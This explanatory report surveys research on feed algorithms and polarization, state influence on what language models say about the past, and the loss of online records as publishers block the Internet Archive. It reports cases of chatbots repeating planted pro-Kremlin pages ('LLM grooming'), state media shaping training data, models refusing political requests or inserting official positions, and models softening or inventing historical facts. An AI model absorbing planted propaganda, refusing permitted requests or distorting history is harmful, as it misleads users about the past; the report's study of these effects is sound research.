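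Meta's role in the project raises a more general doubt. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), Meta could not block findings and had agreed to reject research questions only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. But Wagner says in *Does social media polarize voters?* (University of Wisconsin-Madison) that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first.

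### Turning an algorithm on

All the experiments on Meta's platforms described here took away something people had used for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, without help from X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

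The table shows how far people who switched feeds differed, in percentage points, from those who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

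All three effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. Across all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who got the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after a switch back to chronological order. If this also happens on Facebook, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even though the algorithm had shaped people's views years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Only about a quarter of the participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react differently to it.

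The X and Meta results are closer than they seem, because partisanship and affective polarization did not change on X either. The views that did change were about current events, on which people may have less settled opinions. Polarization can also change if the ranking is designed to change it. Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X, in which a browser extension changed affective polarization by moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between parties up or down the feed.

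The X result also gives Pariser little support. He predicted that filters would show each person a different world, but X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts among political ones for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) as well as for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). Among activists' posts, however, the algorithm mostly promoted those that matched the user's own side. The best evidence here that a feed changes opinions therefore comes from a platform that pushed nearly everyone in the same direction, which is closer to a shifting baseline than to a filter bubble.

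Experiments on individuals may also miss effects that work through other people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that an algorithm can change what people write, because they learn what gets attention. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts written for the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for similar reasons that randomised trials suit individual outcomes much better than society-wide ones such as polarization. The same would be true of AI, since someone who never opens a chatbot can still pick up a baseline from colleagues, teachers and journalists who use one.

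### One answer instead of ten links

In Robertson and colleagues' data, most of the partisan sorting took place when people chose which links to click. An AI assistant removes that step by selecting the sources and combining them. If it relies on the mainstream sites that Google tends to show, a reader who would have clicked on Breitbart gets a more mixed account, which would shrink the filter bubble.

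But small differences in retrieval can matter more when an assistant writes the answer. If personalisation changes one link in ten, two people who make the same search still see nine of the same links. An assistant might build its answer on three pages, so one different page would change a third of the material.

The question itself could produce a bubble even if the assistant knows nothing about the user. Suppose one person asks why the cod have recovered so well since the 1990s, and another asks why they never recovered. An assistant that tends to accept false premises, as GPT-5 did in tests by Suzgun and colleagues, could give them incompatible histories. Wording also affected what Google showed, but a chat question can carry many more of the user's assumptions than a few keywords, and in a long conversation each answer builds on the ones before it. Hannák and colleagues treated similar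 carry-over between searches as noise to remove, whereas chat assistants carry context forward by design.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could go further and learn which version of events a user likes. This is the closest match to what Pariser described, and he would probably say it is harder to see than anything in a search engine. The finding that past clicks didn't measurably affect Google's results offers little reassurance, because it describes how one company had designed its product at the time, and an assistant's developer may design theirs differently.

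There is also strong pressure toward uniformity, because so many people use the same few models. If most of these people get default answers, like GPT-4o's accounts of strikes, they will get roughly the same slant, as users of X did.

The methods researchers used to study the filter bubble would not detect this. Hannák and colleagues, for example, compared users with each other. If an assistant compared the Scotian Shelf cod only with the 1980s, whoever asked, a comparison between users would show no personalisation. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the answers with the logbooks.

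### How much caution does this justify?

Pariser was right that companies were personalising their products, and he had vivid examples. He then reasoned from the technology to its effects on whole societies, but the effects were smaller than he predicted at nearly every step researchers measured. The argument that AI shifts baselines reasons the same way, with even more steps. That is a good reason to expect measured effects to be smaller than predicted here too, especially for the claim that assistants will isolate each user in a private version of the past.

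The filter bubble studies are a weaker reason to dismiss a slant that everyone shares, because most of them didn't test for one. The large experiments also ran for only a few weeks or months, in one country, and measured attitudes to current politics rather than beliefs about how common something was thirty years ago.

Experiments of this length could easily fail to detect a slow drift. If a source moved people by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total after three months would be 0.03, a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. After ten years it would be 1.2, a very large change, if none of it faded. This arithmetic is not evidence that such a drift exists. The same reasoning could also be used to excuse almost any failed prediction of slow harm, so anyone who expects AI to shift baselines this way should say how large they expect the shift to be by a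 given year.

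## Can governments steer what language models say about the past?

If a slant in a popular assistant reaches everyone who uses it, governments have a reason to influence that slant. They can shape the text that models learn from, regulate the companies that build the models, or plant web pages for assistants to find when they search. Anyone with a server can do the last of these, but only a state can dictate what a country's newspapers print or decide which AI services may launch.

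### State media in the training data

The most thorough evidence concerns training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five studies on China and one on 37 other countries. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of training text drawn from Common Crawl.

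About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX (1.64%) contained such passages, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the official wording.

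AI companies rarely disclose exactly what they train their models on, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether the models completed the phrase. GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as large a share as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general, so their training data probably included the official text.

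Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving extra training to Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, and so did ordinary Chinese web pages. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

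The 80% figure measures how often the new answer was friendlier, not how much friendlier. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, and a model that became slightly friendlier on every question would score 100%. The experiment also gave the model its official articles in one concentrated batch, while commercial developers mix them with a vast amount of other text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

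If official text does affect commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable to its government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, without knowing which one answered the question asked in Chinese. They judged that answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons, but chose it only about half the time when the questions were unrelated to China. When another language model was the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

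The study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. This suggests that the difference isn't explained entirely by people writing more warmly about their country in their own language, which they may do with or without censorship. The pattern is only a correlation, and the researchers accept that each of their six results could have a more benign explanation.

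The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated three of the studies with newer ones. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language were more favourable where the press was less free, a very strong correlation (−0.89). Every newer model still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed phrases from state media much more often than the older ones did.

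Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials wrote for Chinese readers, and AI companies later collected the text. But a government could exploit the process deliberately, since state outlets often give their articles away while many independent newspapers charge for theirs. It could also remove text from the web by censoring critics or taking down its own pages. The same process can spread useful information. A smaller study by the team suggests that official vaccine schedules also influence models' answers.

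None of the six studies measured what models say about past events. The questions on China concerned leaders, institutions and the political system. An assistant could praise the Communist Party and still give a sound estimate of how many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. The official text covers history, since documents mentioning Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping matched it more often than average. To find out whether this text shifts a baseline, researchers would have to ask questions about specific years in both languages, such as how much grain a Chinese farmer had available to eat in 1960.

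### China's rules for developers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) came closer to testing memory. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. Many of the questions therefore concerned people and events that the government would prefer the public to forget.

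When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025, and the other seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were from 2023.

The gap in accuracy was less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key parts of the correct answer. The figure was 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the GPT models' range of 6–10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt an answer like this.

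China's regulations give developers a strong reason to restrict such answers. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require AI content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching. The passages that Pan and Xu quote don't mention history, but a truthful account of a massacre or a famine could easily fall under these prohibitions.

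*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (CEIAS, 2026), from a research institute in Bratislava, describes how the assessment works. Developers submit 2,000 test questions, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within official limits. It may wrongly refuse at most 5% of the harmless questions. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. These lists are secret, but CEIAS expects them to include historical events such as Tiananmen. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

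Censored training data could also explain the refusals, because Chinese websites contain little about banned topics. Pan and Xu give three reasons to think this isn't the whole cause:

- Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.
- On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less often, so they were not just technically weaker.
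- ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect.

The comparison between languages is the most convincing of these. Gaps in the training data and deliberate restrictions would both affect sensitive topics most, so the 30 easier questions can't distinguish between them. ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain its openness. They don't claim to have shown that the regulations caused the refusals.

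In April 2026, CEIAS asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive topics, such as a country's treatment of its political opposition, official Chinese statements replaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Mandarin. For GLM-5 alone, the figures were 8% and 62%. The training data may explain this gap, but so could preparation for Chinese government tests, since a developer preparing for one would probably concentrate on how the model answers in Chinese.

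The models scored much better on history than on politics. All four gave clear answers about the history of other countries, although answers about Taiwan often included a statement that it belongs to China, even when the question was about food. The scoring only counted inserted Chinese positions, so it would not have penalized a false account of Kenya's past. Claude scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once in each language.

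### What do American rules say about historical accuracy?

In the United States, an executive order of 23 July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), truth-seeking models prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The order also criticises AI that changes the characteristics of historical figures, according to CADE's *US Executive Order directs agencies to avoid ideologically biased AI models* (2025). One such case occurred in 2024, when Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones.

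The order says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", as Axios reports in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But a company may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else, so the government's preferences could reach ordinary users.

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, expects the order to promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies could lose contracts if their models don't fit an agency's definition of truth-seeking. A buyer can reasonably ask for historical accuracy, but agencies answer to a president who has his own views on American history. Still, the order is much less restrictive than China's system, in which a public service can't launch until it passes a political test.

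American policy may be moving beyond government purchasing. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative but considers the refusals that Meta's Oversight Board found that month a real problem.

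For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply.

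The averages hide large differences. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 4.

The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king in one refusal, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. A model may also refuse because a protest flyer could endanger the person carrying it. The models often cited such risks when they advised against protesting in restrictive countries. The tests don't show how these models describe Thai history, since a model that won't write a flyer against the king may still explain the coups of the last century accurately.

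### Did Russia plant material for chatbots?

A government that controls neither the developer nor much of the training data can still publish pages and hope assistants find them. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some researchers suspect it is meant more for AI systems than for human readers, and call the tactic "LLM grooming". In 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false stories.

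Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), cited in *High-Risk Memories?*, disagree. According to the subtitle of their study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation "reflect information gaps, not manipulation". A data void is a topic that few reliable pages cover. If a question repeats a story that the network invented, a search may find almost nothing but the network's own sites, because few others discuss it. A test built from such stories can produce a high error rate even if the network doesn't affect answers to the questions people usually ask.

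An information gap doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can look for gaps and fill them. Still, NPR's test suggests that planted claims often fail once fact-checkers have responded. The evidence makes it plausible that planted pages appear in chatbots' answers when little else is available, but it doesn't establish that the Pravda network has changed what chatbots say about well-documented events.

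This puts obscure historical events at greater risk than famous ones. A government would have to publish an enormous amount of text to change what assistants say about the Holocaust, but a few dozen pages might be enough to change what they say about a local massacre that only specialists have written about. Private actors can also add text on a large scale, as xAI has done with Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia.

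### How do models describe contested events?

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or political movement had promoted. When a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957, for example, Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

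Five models then wrote about each event in eleven formats, including fact checks, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account. The table shows the share of responses that most of the judges did not rate as closer to the factual account.

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
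| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The last column mostly shows that models write what users ask for. This saves a propagandist some work, but it doesn't affect someone who asks a neutral question. Neutral requests matter more for baselines, and models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright in response to them. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the share ranged from 0.1% of all responses (GPT-4.1 mini) to 1.3% (Mistral 7B).

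Softening was much more common, such as calling a famine that a state caused "agricultural difficulties". GPT-4.1 mini softened or left out the worst facts in about 6% of its responses. This makes the past look more like the present, as a shifting baseline requires, if conditions have improved since the event, but it exaggerates the deterioration if repression has grown worse.

These errors don't look like the work of any particular government. The error rate was 12.2% for events in Russia and 11.4% for Germany, but 22.7% for the United Kingdom. Some of the errors don't match any official version. One model invented a dam failure when asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957.

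Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do better on events that historians have documented thoroughly and broadly agree on. They left multilingual tests to future work, so their results can't show the kind of language effect that Waight and colleagues found. No professional historian helped write the accounts. The models they tested are small or medium-sized, and larger ones may make fewer errors.

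### Who invented the radio?

Language differences appear most clearly in *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of disputed inventions. In June 2026, the researchers used twelve languages to ask eleven models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 21 disputes. They also counted up to eight signs of official commemoration for each claimant, such as a public holiday, a banknote or a place in school curricula.

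| Claimant | National language | Named when asked in it | Named in other languages | Signs of commemoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% | 8 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% | 5 |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | 6 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% | 0 |
| Bürgi (logarithms) | German | 98% | 88% | 0 |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% | 8 |

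Overall, asking in the claimant's national language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of being mentioned to about 64%. Famous English-speaking inventors hardly gained because the models already named them in almost every answer.

State direction may have contributed to the largest gap. A Soviet campaign established Popov as the inventor of radio, and Russia still celebrates Radio Day in his honour every year. The national language's advantage also grew with commemoration across all the claimants. But Choe and Bürgi gained around ten percentage points without any recorded commemoration. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained little of the effect. Guey and colleagues think the cause may simply be how often a name and an invention appear together in each language's training text.

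That text may contain old propaganda as well as ordinary national pride, and the study can't separate them. It measured only whether a model mentioned someone, not whether it accepted the claim. Models presented one inventor as settled fact in only 4.6% of answers. The rate was 11.2% when the question just asked who invented something and 3.1% when it named two rivals. As with the cod, people who already know about the alternative are more likely to hear about it.

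### Wartime atrocities in three languages

Errors about atrocities do more harm than errors about inventors. *High-Risk Memories?* put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian. At best, about half of the answers agreed fully with accounts based on the work of Western and Ukrainian historians. Bard was almost twice as likely to be inaccurate in Russian as in the other two languages, while Bing Chat agreed with the historians least when asked in Ukrainian.

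Russian propaganda does not seem to have caused most of these errors. The Kremlin uses the history of wartime collaboration to demonise Ukrainians, so errors caused by its propaganda should consistently have made them look worse. But some of Bard's errors in Ukrainian made them look better, such as its false claim that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera had personally rejected Nazi ideas. On atrocities against Poles, Bing Chat and ChatGPT answered more accurately in Russian than in the other languages.

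Sparse and conflicting training text seems to explain the errors better than direction by one state, though some of that text may come from state campaigns. Answers about the Babyn Yar massacre were usually accurate, while answers about lesser-known massacres were worse. Even for Babyn Yar, ChatGPT gave 30,000 to 60,000 victims, although the established figure is about 33,000. The researchers collected the answers in September 2023 and asked each chatbot each question only once per language. Newer systems have replaced all three chatbots, so the error rates are out of date.

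### How do chatbots compare with textbooks and monuments?

Governments fixed official versions of the past long before language models existed. A ministry that controls a textbook can decide every sentence in it, and a monument can honour one inventor without mentioning his rivals. Chatbots are fairly balanced by comparison. In the study by Guey and colleagues, only 0.8% of answers about radio, across all languages, presented a single inventor as settled fact. A Russian schoolchild may well hear more about Marconi from a chatbot than on Radio Day.

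A government's textbooks mostly influence people within its borders, but its scripted news can also affect what language models tell people in places where it has no say over the schools. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the model's answers also became friendlier to China's government in Japanese and in traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The effect was smaller in Korean.

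People can also see who published a textbook or put up a monument, but a chatbot can repeat official wording without showing where it came from. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. People who live with a censored press often learn to discount what it prints, but they have less reason to discount the same claim from an American chatbot.

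## Are the original records surviving online?

A reader who suspects that a chatbot is repeating an official version can compare it with what people wrote at the time, if those pages still exist. Links stop working, which is called link rot, when someone deliberately deletes a page, a domain name expires, or a site is carelessly redesigned. A page can also change while its address still works, which is called content drift.

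Content drift can do more harm to a baseline than link rot because readers get no warning. Readers who see an error message at least know that something is missing. But if a fisheries department overwrites the same page each year with its latest stock estimate, the link still works, but last year's figure is gone.

### How much has disappeared?

The best-known measurement of link rot is *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The researchers drew a random sample of about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023, almost a million in total, and tried to open every page in October and November 2023. They counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes.

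By this measure, 38% of the pages from 2013 had disappeared, as had 25% of the whole sample. Even among pages that Common Crawl had collected in spring 2023, 8% had disappeared by the autumn. Most of the missing pages were individual pages on websites that still worked.

Chapekis and colleagues also checked the references in about 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. About 54% of the articles had at least one dead reference, but only 11% of all the references were dead. The 11% figure better reflects how often a reader who follows a reference will find nothing there.

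These estimates could be too low, because Pew ignored content drift and counted a page as available if the server sent an error message without an error code. They could also be too high, because Pew counted a page as gone if it had moved without a forwarding address. The trend also can't simply be extended into the future, because age isn't the only thing that matters. Pages from 2017 were less likely to have disappeared (26%) than pages from 2019 (32%).

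A later study from Old Dominion University found that 65% of 27.3 million web addresses from 1996 to 2021 no longer worked in 2023, according to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*. The study covered older pages than Pew did and used a different sampling method, so the higher figure doesn't mean link rot has accelerated. Most of the pages stopped working within their first few years, while some of the oldest survived. A 38% loss in one decade therefore doesn't imply that 38% of the remaining pages will disappear in the next.

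A dead web address matters much less if someone has kept a copy of the page. The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library, runs the largest public collection of these copies, the Wayback Machine. The Archive checked all 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data, including the links from news, government and Wikipedia pages.

| | Copy in the Wayback Machine | No copy there |
|---|---|---|
| Still online | 56% | 18% |
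| Gone | 16% | 10% |

About a quarter of the pages had disappeared, but only a tenth of all pages had disappeared without a copy in the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive understates this result when it tells publishers that it has saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. It has saved about 60% of them (16 out of 26). The 15% is a share of all pages, including those still online.

The result also overstates the Archive's coverage. The Archive has imported recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample, so it was bound to have nearly all the recent pages. Among the general web pages from 2013, it had copies of only about 38% of the missing ones, which leaves nearly a quarter of that year's pages with neither a working address nor a copy. The Archive relied on server codes and didn't read the pages, so some of the copies may contain nothing useful.

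### How does a web archive work?

A web archive runs a crawler, a program that loads a page, saves a dated copy and follows the links to more pages. The crawler returns later and saves a new copy alongside the old one. Someone who enters an address in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can pick a date and see the page as it was then. The Internet Archive also saves pages that users submit and imports collections from other organisations. It now holds more than one trillion pages, going back to 1996.

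Dated copies are the main defence against content drift. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that journalists use them to show that a newspaper or a government agency changed a text after publishing it. But the copies don't show a change that someone makes and reverses between two visits by the crawler.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a public file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the request, as The Intercept (2023) explains. Owners who want more certainty can set their servers to refuse the crawler. An exclusion can also hide existing archived copies. Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register* in the Wayback Machine gets a message that the Internet Archive has excluded the address.

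Crawlers also miss many pages whose owners haven't tried to block them. The Internet Archive lists paywalls, login screens and pages that depend heavily on scripts among its limits. A crawler captures only the version of a personalised page that the site serves it, and it doesn't capture what people read in most phone apps. Conversations with chatbots are private unless a user publishes them. A historian may therefore find a news article from 2026 but not the AI summary that many people read instead.

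### Why did publishers start blocking the Archive?

Some news publishers fear that AI companies they have blocked from their websites will take their articles from the Wayback Machine instead. In late 2025 the *New York Times* began blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers outright, objecting that the Wayback Machine gave everyone, including AI companies, unauthorised access to its articles. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the *Guardian* took a milder approach. It filtered its articles out of one of the Archive's search tools and out of the interfaces that let software request pages in bulk, but left its home pages and topic pages in place.

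In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, counted 241 news sites in nine countries whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper company in the United States, owned at least 80% of them, so one company's decision accounted for around 200 sites.

Deck and Tameez (2026) report in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that the count had reached 382 sites in ten countries by May. Of these, 342 were local news sites, and many belonged to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States. This count isn't fully comparable with the earlier one, because Deck and Tameez added another crawler to their list and checked sites outside their original database. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from these changes.

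The January count also includes a crawler name that the Archive says it doesn't use, because publishers block it thinking they are blocking the Archive. A publisher that blocks only this name wants to keep the Archive out but hasn't stopped any copying. The USA Today Co. sites, which make up most of the count, also block a crawler that the Archive does use.

### Have AI companies been scraping the Archive?

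No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The *Guardian* found frequent visits from the Internet Archive in its logs, but these show only that the Archive was copying articles. A *Times* spokesperson said that AI companies were using the paper's articles from the Archive, but gave no example in the statement The Next Web quotes. The Next Web also cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found data from the Archive in major training datasets. That finding makes publishers' fear reasonable, but it doesn't show that blocking the Archive would have kept any particular newspaper's articles out of those datasets.

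The Archive goes too far in the other direction when it calls the publishers' concerns "unfounded". It relies on an interview with Deck, who said only that the publishers he had spoken to lacked direct evidence. Publishers can't see who downloads their articles from the Archive's servers, but the Archive can, and it says it limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for scraping. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, defended it in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) and has repeatedly called it collateral damage in a conflict between publishers and AI companies.

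Publishers do have a wider problem with scraping. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, the *Financial Times* found one account that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from some 700,000 internet addresses. Reach, a British newspaper group, reports more than 100 million successful scrapes in six months. If scrapers can take that much directly, blocking the Archive does little to stop them. However, better defences on the publishers' own sites would make an open copy elsewhere more attractive to scrapers.

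The Internet Archive has also reported waves of heavy automated traffic to the Wayback Machine. It now blocks visitors who appear to make too many requests, and it has apologised to people it blocked by mistake. It didn't identify the source of the traffic, so this isn't evidence against AI companies in particular. But the blocking could make historical research harder, because someone comparing several hundred old versions of a page looks a lot like a bot.

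### The October pledge

On 30 October, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised websites a common way to opt their content out of AI training. Publishers currently have to name each company's crawler separately. With the new system, they can add one general instruction to their robots.txt file.

Anthropic has begun to apply the system, and OpenAI plans to follow within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google sometime that year. The instruction covers only future training, which remains allowed by default.

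An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and hasn't yet reviewed it. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* points out that nothing forces the companies to comply. It also reports that only 0.15% of about a billion requests by the four companies' crawlers in 30 days were for robots.txt files. A crawler can read the file once and then load thousands of pages, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that crawlers ignore the file. The figure amounts to 1.5 million checks across some 50 websites, or about 1,000 per site per day.

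In a stronger objection, Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls the system useless because none of the four companies has promised to avoid data that others collected, such as Common Crawl. The same gap exists for the Wayback Machine. In a January comment reprinted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), the developer Nick Heer pointed out that neither AI scrapers nor the Internet Archive applies a website's robots.txt rules to archived copies of its pages. Articles from a newspaper that refuses training could therefore still reach a model through an archive. To remove the publishers' reason for blocking, AI companies would have to promise to check the original website's rules before training on an archived copy.

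The pledge could still help a little. Publishers can now object to training without objecting to all copying, and some may decide this is enough to let the Archive back in. Publishers in the United States and Britain are also lobbying for laws requiring bots to identify themselves and their purpose, which would make it easier to admit an archive while keeping out an AI company.

### What does this do to baselines?

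AI can weaken the evidence about the past without altering any records, because the conflict over training data stops people from making copies. If nobody copies a local news story in 2026 and its publisher goes out of business in 2031, the story may be lost. This damage is hard to measure today because most of the uncopied articles are still on the publishers' websites.

AI is only one cause, and it may not be the main one. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that AI companies were the catalyst for the latest round of a very old fight over the Archive. The *Times* already had a rule against a crawler associated with the Archive in 2023, though The Intercept notes that the crawler's connection to the Archive isn't straightforward. Most of the link rot that Pew measured has nothing to do with AI.

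Website owners can also delete their own archives. In October 2026 many old articles disappeared from Jezebel, an American feminist website founded in 2007. *Who Owns a Newsroom's Memory?* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises reports that more than 100 disappeared, while an editor at a sister site believed that at least 1,000 had gone from the two sites together. Many of the missing articles dealt with abortion and rape. Some soon came back, often without the writers' names. The company that owns Jezebel disputes important parts of this account.

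A selective loss like this is worse for measuring change than a much larger random one. Suppose a website published 1,000 articles in 2015, 100 of them about abortion. If 380 articles vanish at random, about 10% of the rest will still be about abortion, and a researcher who treats the articles as a sample will have a margin of error about a quarter wider. If the owner instead removes only 50 of the articles about abortion, the site loses just 5% of its output, but the share about abortion falls to 5.3%. The subject then seems to have received about half as much attention as it did.

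Blocking by publishers is selective too, because it removes a few American chains' local news from web archives. Local papers are often the only ones to report what a flat in their town costs or how often the river floods. If a researcher counts flood stories in archived local papers and finds far fewer after 2025, the cause might be the blocking instead of the weather. Researchers can correct for this if they know which sites dropped out and when, so Nieman Lab's lists may be useful long after the dispute ends.

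### Who else keeps copies?

Most publishers keep their own archives, and newspapers that still print also leave paper copies, so a blocked article is not lost. But a publisher's archive lasts only as long as someone pays for it, and more than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004, according to Techdirt. The publisher also has the most interest in quietly correcting an article, which is why Fortune (2026) considers a third party's copy harder to corrupt. Graham, who is not a neutral source, says a senior researcher at the *Times* once thanked him for material that the paper couldn't find in its own archives.

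National libraries offer better protection. Legal deposit laws require publishers to give a national library a copy of what they publish, and some countries have extended these laws to websites. Since Britain did so in 2013, its deposit libraries have been able to copy British websites without permission, but readers usually have to visit a reading room to see the copies. The United States, where 93% of the sites in Nieman Lab's May count are based, has no law that lets a library copy all of the country's websites without permission.

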